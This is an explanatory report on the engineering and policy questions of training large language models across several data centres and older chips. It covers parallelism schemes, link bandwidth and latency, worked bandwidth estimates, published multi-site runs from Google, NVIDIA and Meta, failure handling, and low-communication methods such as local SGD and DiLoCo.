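# Training AI models across many data centres and older chips, and what it means for compute limits

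## What a large training run needs and what limits it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model in portions, adjusting the parameters after each one so that the model predicts the text a little better. Companies usually do this over weeks or months in one data centre, on thousands of specialised processors, or chips, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chips are housed together mainly because they have to exchange results constantly.

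Some developers spread one training run over several data centres, and a run can also combine chips of different ages. Engineers care about this because a single location may not have enough electricity. Governments care because export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, and because some AI laws impose duties once a model's training uses more than a set amount of computation.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually full public account of how Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Larger runs have followed, but they work in much the same way.

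### One training step

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each training step processes one batch of tokens, and for most of Llama's run a batch held 16 million. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers (Llama has 126) and compute a probability for every possible next token. Comparing those probabilities with the actual text gives the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which holds one number per parameter, showing how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to update all the parameters before the next batch is processed.

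Meta planned a training schedule of 1.2 million steps. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the parameters the last one produced. A developer who wants to finish sooner can therefore only make each step faster, by dividing its work among more chips, or take fewer steps with larger batches.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of them done per second, and a run's training compute is the total number it takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived an estimate that the field still uses. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much again. Over D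 training tokens that gives

C ≈ 6ND.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports. The rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this term is usually small for large models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the result depends on which parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026) follows the common practice of counting only the active parameters. By that count, Trinity Large, with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and 17 trillion training tokens, took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would make the result about thirty times larger.

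The formula doesn't include the kind of chip or its location. Moving half of a run to another city doesn't change C unless the split makes learning less efficient, so that the developer has to train on more tokens to reach the same quality. The factor by which this increases C is the compute penalty.

How long the arithmetic takes depends on the chips' peak speed and on utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful model arithmetic. Meta reached 38 to 43%, or about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip in the main configuration. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70% as the range that developers of frontier models have reported. At Meta's rate, 16,384 chips finish one 16-million-token step in about six seconds and the whole run in about 67 days. The actual duration was 72 days according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing,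 in its 2024 forecast *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

### Sharing a step among chips

A single chip could not train a model this large, however long it ran, because the model would not fit in its memory. Training takes ten bytes of memory per parameter for the model and its optimiser, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). For 405 billion parameters, that is about 4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 51 of them to store the model and optimiser, and intermediate results need further memory. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work, which differ greatly in what data the chips exchange and how often.

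Data parallelism makes copies of the whole model, called replicas, and each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. This exchange, called synchronisation, happens once per step and involves a lot of data. Meta added up gradients as 32-bit numbers, which comes to 1.6 terabytes per replica for 405 billion parameters. The exchange can run in the background, because each layer's gradient can be sent as soon as the backward pass has finished with that layer, while the chips work on the next.

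Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several chips, so that each chip computes part of the same matrix multiplication. The chips must pool their partial results before any of them can go on to the next layer. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) analyses a scheme that needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for every microbatch (a small slice of the batch). In a model with 126 layers, the chips would have to wait for 504 exchanges per microbatch.

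Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its output, the activations, to the next stage on the forward pass and receives gradients from it on the backward pass, so only neighbouring stages communicate. For a stage of eight layers, tensor parallelism across eight chips produces 28 times the traffic that the stage sends across one boundary, according to the formulas of Narayanan and colleagues. However, pipeline parallelism leaves chips idle for part of each step, because later stages wait for the first microbatch to reach them and early stages wait for the last ones to finish. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time, so 16 stages with only 16 microbatches would be idle for nearly half of each step. Using more microbatches reduces the idle time, as does giving each chip several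 smaller blocks of layers, though using smaller blocks multiplies the traffic.

Distance slows some of these methods more than others. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. Tensor parallelism over that distance would add at least 2.5 seconds of waiting to every microbatch, when the whole step should take six seconds. With data parallelism, the delay occurs only once per step and hardly matters. Pipeline parallelism falls in between. Its messages are small enough for a slow link, but a stage sits idle until its input arrives.

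Data parallelism suits long distances because the timing of its communication tolerates delay, even though it sends a lot of data. When Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, the data-parallel traffic between the two halves of the cluster ran at 13 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 terabytes per second for pipeline traffic. Data parallelism therefore needs a long link to have high capacity, which operators can buy, but they cannot reduce the link's delay below the limit set by the speed of light.

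Meta therefore used tensor parallelism to split layers across groups of eight chips, with each group inside one server. Sixteen groups formed a pipeline that held one replica of the model on 128 chips, and 128 replicas ran in parallel. Meta added context parallelism when training on very long texts. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning infrastructure, produces the same eight-way tensor split when given Meta's model and cluster, because a wider split would send tensor-parallel traffic out of the server and over slower links.

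Slower links can still work for data parallelism if each replica has more to do between exchanges, because computing time grows with the number of tokens a replica handles while the gradient stays the same size. Google's TPU v5p chips come in pods, groups with very fast internal links. How To Scale Your Model gives a minimum of about 71,000 tokens per pod in each step to keep communication from becoming the bottleneck in a run across several pods. That is easy to meet when the pods share a data-centre network. Past a critical batch size, however, extra tokens mostly repeat what the gradient already contains, so the added compute produces little learning. Kaplan and colleagues put that size at 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models they could train in 2020. Meta has since used a batch of 16 million.

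Lockstep also makes a training run fragile. In 54 days of its run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned and most of those due to hardware. A single failed chip could force the entire job to restart, and a single slow one could hold back thousands of others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that goodput, the share of machine time that goes into useful training steps, still stayed above 90%, mainly because software handled nearly all the recoveries.

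### How fast the links are

NVIDIA's NVLink connects the chips inside a server. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a chip-industry analysis firm, lists its speed as 450 gigabytes per second in each direction for an H100. The same chip's connection to the rest of the data centre runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Bandwidth also drops between groups of chips in the same building. Meta provided full bandwidth within blocks of 3,072 chips, but between blocks it provided only a seventh of what the chips could have used.

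| Link | Speed in each direction | Against an H100's NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip in an H100 server | 450 GB/s per chip | 1 |
| Server to server in a data centre | 50 GB/s per chip | 1/9 |
| Between pods of TPU v5p chips | 6.25 GB/s per chip | 1/72 |
| Home internet, assuming 1 Gbit/s | 0.125 GB/s per household | 1/3,600 |

A site is one data centre or campus whose chips share a fast local network. Links between sites do not fit the table because their speed depends on how much fibre the operator puts into use. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that connections between large data centres could reach a total of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. The lower figure equals the combined speed of the network ports on 10,000 H100s, so a well-funded company could link its own campuses at far higher speeds than a household connection. The table's home figure is an assumption, and many households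 have slower connections. Even at that speed, a single Llama gradient would take more than three and a half hours to send.

### What separates chip generations

Narayanan and colleagues used NVIDIA's A100 chip in 2021. The H100 followed it, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Peak at 8 bits | no support | 1,979 | 4,500 |
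| Peak at 4 bits | no support | no support | 9,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| NVLink, each direction | 300 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The rows other than peak speed often determine how much of that speed a run can use. An H100 can do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so software that fetches data inefficiently leaves the arithmetic units idle. Memory size determines how many chips a replica needs. Llama's 4 terabytes require 51 H100s but only 23 B200s. The number format matters because halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles the speed. Meta trained Llama in 16 bits. A developer who can train in 8 bits gets no speedup from doing so on an A100.

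The newer links also connect more chips to each other. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single NVLink network, compared with eight chips in an H100 server.

Power per chip has also gone up. An H100 draws 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis describes a B200 version that draws 1,200. But speed has risen faster than power. Epoch AI found that peak FLOP/s per watt improved by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024 across the chips that developers used for training. Analysts often measure the computing power of a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. This is useful for totals, but it is a poor guide to whether the chips can work together on one model, because it usually leaves out memory, links and formats.

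### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Debates about splitting training runs tend to merge three separate constraints. The first is how many chips, and of which kinds, a buyer can obtain, given what factories produce and what export rules allow. The second is how much electricity is available at a single site. The third is the legal compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on duties such as reporting or testing. Strictly speaking, this threshold is not a limit, because the developer remains free to cross it.

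Splitting a run across data centres addresses the electrical constraint more directly than any other. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other overheads, which comes to 27 megawatts for the Llama run. When thousands of chips paused together to wait for a data exchange, Meta's power consumption could swing by tens of megawatts in an instant. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts by 2025. Few places can supply many times that on short notice.

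If Meta had split its run evenly between two campuses, each would have needed about 13.5 megawatts instead of 27. The company would still have had to buy all 16,000 chips, and the training compute would still have been 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or more if splitting the run carried a compute penalty. Using older chips may help a buyer who cannot get new ones, but it raises the power bill and does not change the amount of training compute counted under the law.

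Epoch AI projected in 2024 that a single campus could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and a network of sites across the United States up to 2 × 10³⁰. It estimated that chip manufacturing would allow a run of around 9 × 10²⁹, with wide uncertainty. On those central estimates, a company that spread training across enough sites to escape the power limit would soon run into the chip limit. These forecasts are two years old and their exact values deserve little trust, but the order in which the limits apply is still informative.

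Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that low-communication methods, in which replicas synchronise rarely, change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. They also worry that someone could split a run across several cloud providers to hide it from a regulator. This would make the run's total compute harder to observe without reducing it.

### Distributed and decentralised

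Two different kinds of training use these techniques. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one central entity coordinates a run across physically distant pools of compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They call it "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and there is no central coordinator, as with INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet on machines from many contributors. Large companies want more power than one site can supply, while the people behind decentralised projects mostly want an alternative to the large companies.

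The "no coordinator" part of the definition is stricter than practice. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote, and that full decentralisation remained a stated goal. For now, the more useful test is whether one organisation supplies the chips, as in distributed training, or many parties do, as in decentralised training. This is also the difference that matters for policy, because a regulator can find and question a company with five campuses much more easily than a few thousand volunteers.

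Other writers do not always distinguish "distributed" from "decentralized" training. Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, and Narayanan and colleagues use it for a cluster in a single building. Many sources treat the two words as synonyms, and some, including Epoch AI, have used "decentralized" both for one company's linked data centres and for volunteers on the internet. A claim that "decentralized training" can reach a very large scale may therefore be about a company with private fibre between its campuses, and imply very little about home computers.

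## Splitting a synchronised run across sites

The simplest way to train one model at two sites is to put complete replicas of it at each, so that only data-parallel traffic crosses the long link. If the sites combine their gradients at every step, they make the same updates as a single site would. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, describes this as mathematically equivalent to a run in one cluster, so it needs no extra compute. It does add waiting time and require more network capacity and engineering.

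### How the sites combine their gradients

Once each site has added up the gradients from its own replicas, both sites need the sum of the two results. They get it through an operation called an all-reduce.

When there are two sites, each site splits its gradient into two halves. Site A sends its first half to B, while B sends its second half to A. Each site adds the half it receives to its own matching half, so B now has the finished first half and A has the finished second half. They then swap finished halves, and both apply the same update. In total, each site sends as much data as one whole gradient.

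A ring all-reduce extends this to M sites, each linked to two neighbours. The sites divide the gradient into M parts. In each of the first M − 1 rounds, every site passes one part to the next site, which adds its own values to it. Each site then holds one finished part, and another M − 1 rounds carry the finished parts to all sites. In total, each site sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient. This equals one gradient for two sites and stays below two for any number of sites, so adding sites lengthens the ring but adds little traffic to each link.

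Each site has thousands of chips with their own gradients, so NVIDIA's training software combines them in three stages. Chips at each site first combine their gradients over the fast local network, leaving each chip with a slice of the site's total. The sites then combine matching slices over the long link, and each site distributes the result over its local network. This way, the long link doesn't have to carry a separate gradient for every replica.

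### Delay from distance and delay from volume

The time for an exchange has two parts:

exchange time ≈ (length of the route × 5 microseconds per km) + (data sent ÷ capacity of the link)

In the two-site scheme, the data make two trips, one after the other. If the sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, the distance adds a total delay of 10 milliseconds. More capacity shortens the time needed to transmit the data, but not this delay. Real routes are also slower than a straight fibre. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, roughly double the ideal.

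Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. That seems too pessimistic for data parallelism, since 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a six-second step.

The delay becomes serious when software breaks the exchange into many small messages that have to wait for one another. Li and colleagues simulated a job with 1,024 GPUs in each data-parallel group and 62 separate exchanges per step. Raising the link's delay to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 kilometres of fibre, made each step much longer, because each message carried so little data that the delay made up most of its transfer time. In their simulation of a 100,000-GPU production job with a different layout, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened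 the step by only 7%.

Distance slows training more when packets are lost. The sender needs at least a round trip to discover and repair a loss, and the usual protocol resends everything after the missing packet. When Li and colleagues added a loss rate of 0.02% to the production simulation, the same increase in delay lengthened the step by 30% instead of 7%. With pipeline parallelism across the buildings, the step took almost twice as long. Packets are lost more than 20 times as often between Meta's regions as inside a building, so a long link needs low loss as well as high bandwidth.

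### A worked example

This example divides a model with 405 billion parameters evenly between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. It assumes that each gradient value takes 16 bits, so one gradient is 405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 terabits. Meta added up gradients in 32 bits, which would double every capacity below. The example also assumes that a step takes six seconds, close to what Meta's reported chip speed implies for Llama 3.1 at a single site.

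The capacity needed depends mostly on whether the chips can keep working during the exchange.

| How the exchange fits into the step | Time available | Capacity in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop, and the developer accepts a 5% delay | 0.3 seconds | 22 Tbit/s |
| Exchange runs during the backward pass | 4 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Exchange runs during the whole step | 6 seconds | 1.1 Tbit/s |

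Distance accounts for only 10 milliseconds in each of these cases. A real run would struggle to reach the lower bound in the last row, since no gradients exist until the backward pass begins. The middle row assumes that gradients become available steadily through the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic. Developers who add up gradients over many microbatches before sending them have less time than that.

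None of these capacities is unusual for a large company. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a far larger run, in which one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second in each direction. A single pair could therefore provide the capacity needed in even the most demanding row.

A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, by contrast, would take almost 11 minutes to send the gradient for six seconds of work. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied existing synchronous methods on GPUs joined by slow wide-area links and found that workers spent an average of 65.8% of their running time on synchronisation. The method is much the same as on private fibre, but the links have less capacity.

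### Hiding the exchange, and the limit on longer steps

Developers overlap the exchange with computation so that chips spend less time waiting. Meta's software sends each layer's gradient while the backward pass continues and fetches parameters for coming layers in advance, so only the first layer's traffic has no computation to overlap with. NVIDIA splits the traffic between sites into chunks and sends them while other work runs. Overlap hides both kinds of delay until the chips run out of other work, after which they have to wait for the transfer to finish.

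A developer could try to make each step longer. If a run must finish in time T, with D training tokens and B tokens per batch, then

time per step = T × B ÷ D.

For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, a 16-million-token batch and a run of 67 days, this gives 5.9 seconds per step. Doubling the batch would double the time per step and halve the number of exchanges. Past the critical batch size, though, the developer would have to train on more data to reach the same quality, which would use up the time the larger batch was meant to save.

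Epoch AI relies on work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. By that rule, a run with four times the data can use batches only twice as large, so it needs twice as many steps and, with the same deadline, has half the time for each. If the developer also makes the model four times larger, training compute rises sixteenfold. The gradient is four times larger and must be sent in half the time, so the link needs eight times the capacity. Demands on the network therefore rise steeply as runs grow, but more slowly than the demand for chips. This helps explain why the network is such a small part of the budget in Epoch AI's design.

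### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

That design is for a run about 1,300 times the size of Llama's. It puts data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them to show that sites with roughly this much spare power exist.

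Together the sites would supply 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips. At 30% utilisation, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, training would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

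Allowing 5% of that for synchronisation gives roughly a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. The gradient is 1.15 petabits, which links of 6 petabits per second would carry in about 190 milliseconds. Traffic runs both ways round the ring, so each direction carries slightly less than one gradient. Even if communication did not overlap with computation at all, the split would add at most five days to the 100.

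Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The requirement is this high largely because the model is a mixture of experts. The sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, but the chips use only 4 trillion of them to process each token. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need the same amount of arithmetic but only an eighteenth of the capacity between sites.

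Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 1% to construction costs. The network estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI considers cheap, and its equipment list has no entry for the optical transceivers at the ends of the fibres. At 800 gigabits per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, a price assumed here for illustration, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would still be a small expense, at around 4% of construction costs, or less than 2% once the chips are included.

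Epoch AI nevertheless thinks companies will prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and distant sites complicate the software. Building in many places means dealing with different regulators, permits and local shortages of labour and materials, and fibre that crosses state lines needs its own permits. A single campus is also more flexible, because it can run any training method that works across sites, and a future method that needs heavy communication might only work there. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming can grow to 10 gigawatts.

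The case for splitting a run across sites rests almost entirely on the limits of the electricity grid. In the United States, requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and few transmission lines can deliver several gigawatts to one place. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about one gigawatt and to link several sites for totals above 10 gigawatts. It is less sure what they will do between those sizes.

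### What companies have run

Google has trained models across data centres since at least the first Gemini generation, described in *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers a later run in more detail. The other substantial accounts are NVIDIA's report on a controlled test and Li and colleagues' description of Meta's production system. OpenAI also split GPT-4.5's training across sites but has published very little about how it did so.

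| Run | Sites and distance | Scale | Published efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Several data centres, distance not published | Pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, number not published | Goodput of 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several data centres, distance not published | Pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, number not published | 93.4% of time spent computing |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
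| NVIDIA's test with a 340-billion-parameter model | Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Over 96% of single-site throughput |
| Meta, from Llama 4 onwards | Several buildings, exact distances not published | 100,000 GPUs | "High" utilisation, no figure |

Only NVIDIA's test compares a split run with the same run in one place. NVIDIA first trained its model, Nemotron-4 340B, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then moved half the work to Ashburn, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. This is good evidence that a synchronised run can be split across 1,000 kilometres without slowing much, and it fits the arithmetic above. But NVIDIA sells the hardware and promotes the software it tested, and it does not give the capacity of the link, so it is unclear how much bandwidth the result required. The test also used less than a fifth as many chips as Llama 3.1.

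Google's percentages reflect how much time the run lost to failures and interruptions, and don't compare it with a run at a single site. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. If goodput means time spent on useful steps, the figure for Gemini 2.5 is about 89%, because about 4.5% of the steps that Google computed were replays or rollbacks.

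Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 2.5 used between 2 and 20 pods and suspects that they were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in Ohio. If that is right, the run is strong evidence that many pods can be synchronised, but little evidence that this works over long distances.

Meta's runs raise the same doubt. Li and colleagues report that 99% of messages between its buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, so nearly all of the traffic travels through at most 17 kilometres of fibre. The links between buildings provide an eighth to a third of the bandwidth the chips could use. Meta places data parallelism across buildings, pipeline parallelism across network zones within a building, and everything else inside a single zone. With this arrangement, 11.3% of traffic crosses between buildings.

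Data parallelism isn't always the best choice for the longest link. On a testbed with link capacity cut to a sixteenth, Li and colleagues found that a dense 17-billion-parameter model trained 28% faster with data parallelism between clusters than with pipeline parallelism. But for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. More experts mean more gradients to exchange, while the activations passed between pipeline stages stay the same size. The tests used at most 128 GPUs, so the percentages may not carry over to production. The reversal still matters because many models, including Google's recent Gemini models, are mixtures of experts.

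Li and colleagues also built a program that searches for better configurations. Those it found beat the production settings by up to 65% on the small testbed, but by only 1 to 8% in simulations of the 100,000-GPU job. Meta's engineers had apparently already achieved most of the possible speed at the distances they use.

Meta's production runs were still synchronised in 2026. In 2024, Patel and colleagues had believed that developers were moving back to asynchronous training, in which replicas do not wait for one another, because synchronised runs would stop scaling. Li and colleagues say they will consider alternatives, including less frequent synchronisation, once these are ready for production.

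### Networks for larger runs

Several companies have since announced networks for much larger runs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network linking AI data centres, including new "Fairwater" sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. These sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. Some was newly built and some was older fibre it already owned and repurposed, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The network also connects older generations of Microsoft's supercomputers.

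Microsoft says it built so far away because of the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, says nobody else had yet needed to train across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. The announcements establish that the link exists, but neither names a model that Microsoft trained across the two sites or gives an efficiency figure, so they provide little evidence of how well a run performs on it.

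*What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that Google can connect 134,000 of its eighth-generation TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. For NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, the figures are 80,000 and 960,000 respectively. The announcement reports no training run at that size.

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes two networks. Virgo links the chips within a data centre, with up to 47 petabits per second between its two halves. Traffic between sites travels over Jupiter, an older Google network that also connects the chips to storage and general-purpose computers. Google gives no capacity for Jupiter's links between sites, and without that figure we can't tell what kind of training a million chips could do together. The 6 petabits per second that Epoch AI's design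 needs between distant sites is about an eighth of what Virgo provides inside one data centre.

Equipment makers expect demand for such links to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment for these links, but that delay, congestion and lost packets will keep two linked clusters from behaving like one.

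### Failures, checkpoints and scheduling

Patel and colleagues note that in a synchronised run, one chip running 10% slow can slow the whole job by 10%. If a chip fails, all the others may have to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser.

The frequency of interruptions depends mainly on the number of chips. Meta had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, the run would lose about a third of its time.

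Hardware failures interrupted the training of Gemini 2.5 several times an hour. Google's earlier system could wait ten minutes or more for replacement machines. The newer one drops the affected group of chips, loses tens of seconds, and continues on the rest at about 97% of normal speed. For Gemini Ultra, Google had kept spare copies of the model's state in memory so that the run could recover without reading a checkpoint from storage. Goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, rose from 85% to 97% for its largest job.

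A chip that miscalculates can do more damage than one that stops working, since the all-reduce adds one site's bad gradient to the update at every site. Google expected these silent errors to affect Gemini Ultra's training every week or two. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the chips' intermediate values. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption.

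Splitting a run between two sites adds the risk that the link between them will break. Each site would still hold a complete model and could continue alone with a smaller batch, but if both continued, their parameters would drift apart. The developer therefore has to continue the run at one site, leave the second idle or give it different work, and bring the second site up to date when the link returns. In the 405-billion-parameter example, the model and optimiser take up about 4 terabytes, which would take 1.5 seconds to send at 22 terabits per second and 30 seconds at 1.1. The main loss is half the computing power while the link is down.

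Scheduling also becomes harder. The operator has to reserve chips at every site for the same weeks and divide each batch so that the sites finish together. Epoch AI's design gives each site a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power, which is straightforward only when the chips are alike.

A run across many sites could change those shares to move work away from a region during a peak in electricity demand and continue a little more slowly, whereas a run on a single campus would have to slow down or stop. Norris and colleagues (2025), whom Epoch AI cites, found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity on the American grid for data centres willing to cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

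## Training with infrequent synchronisation

Synchronising the two halves of a 405-billion-parameter run at every step takes more than a terabit per second of bandwidth. A developer with less can let each replica train alone for many steps between synchronisations, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold or more. But the split run then no longer makes the same updates as a run at one site, so it may need extra compute to reach the same quality.

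### Local SGD and why replicas drift apart

The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, it multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. In local SGD, every replica starts from the same parameters and takes H steps of SGD on its own data. The replicas then average their parameters, and each continues from the average. If H = 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H equals the length of the whole run, the replicas train separately and average their parameters once at the end.

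Between averages the replicas drift apart. Each sees different text, so their first gradients differ slightly and their first steps end at different points. From then on they also compute gradients at different points, which can push them further apart. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, put a limit on the drift:

average squared distance from the mean ≤ 4η²G²H²

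Here η is the learning rate and G is a bound on the size of the gradients. Doubling H doubles the distance the replicas may drift, and lowering the learning rate reduces it.

Drift matters because the average of gradients taken at different points is not the gradient at the average point. If the replicas stay close together, the difference is small, and averaging cancels much of the noise in their separate gradients. If they drift too far apart, the averaged model may be worse than the models that went into it. This can happen because a neural network's loss is not convex (shaped like a single bowl). With a convex loss, the averaged model's loss would never be higher than the average of the replicas' losses.

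Stich proved that, for strongly convex problems, local SGD learns as much per gradient as synchronised training if H grows no faster than √(T/(Kb)), where T is the number of steps, K is the number of replicas and b is the number of examples per replica in each step. He cites a later analysis of non-convex problems that allows H to grow only as fast as T^¼ × K^(−¾). Both results leave out constants, so they do not give a usable value of H for a language model, but they do imply that more replicas have to synchronise more often.

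### DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to language models at Google DeepMind. The method, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, uses two optimisers, one inside each replica and another for the shared model.

1. Every replica copies the shared parameters θ.
2. Each replica i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of that parameter's past gradients.
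3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The replicas average these differences to get the outer gradient, Δ.
4. An outer step uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the cycle starts again.

The two updates are

inner step: θᵢ ← AdamW(θᵢ, gᵢ), repeated H times

outer step: θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv), with Δ = the average of (θ − θᵢ) and v ← μv + Δ

where gᵢ is the replica's ordinary gradient. The outer gradient is not a true gradient of anything, but it plays the same role. It points from the new parameters back towards the old ones, so subtracting it moves the shared model in the direction the replicas went. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step would simply average the replicas, as local SGD does. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, written here in a common form, in which v carries over part of the earlier outer gradients. Douillard and colleagues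 found that η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 worked well, while plain averaging did poorly.

The main experiment started with a model of 150 million parameters that had been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. Eight replicas then took 64,000 inner steps each, synchronising every 500 steps, or only 128 times in total. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

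| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Synchronised at every step, batch 8 times larger | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, H = 500 | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo performed better than synchronised training with the same compute and number of steps, while communicating 500 times less often. The comparison probably overstates DiLoCo's advantage, because the synchronised run's eightfold batch may be well past the critical size for such a small model. The run in the last row split the same compute into more, smaller updates, and it performed better than DiLoCo but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge this loss of efficiency and attribute it to outer updates that act like too large a batch.

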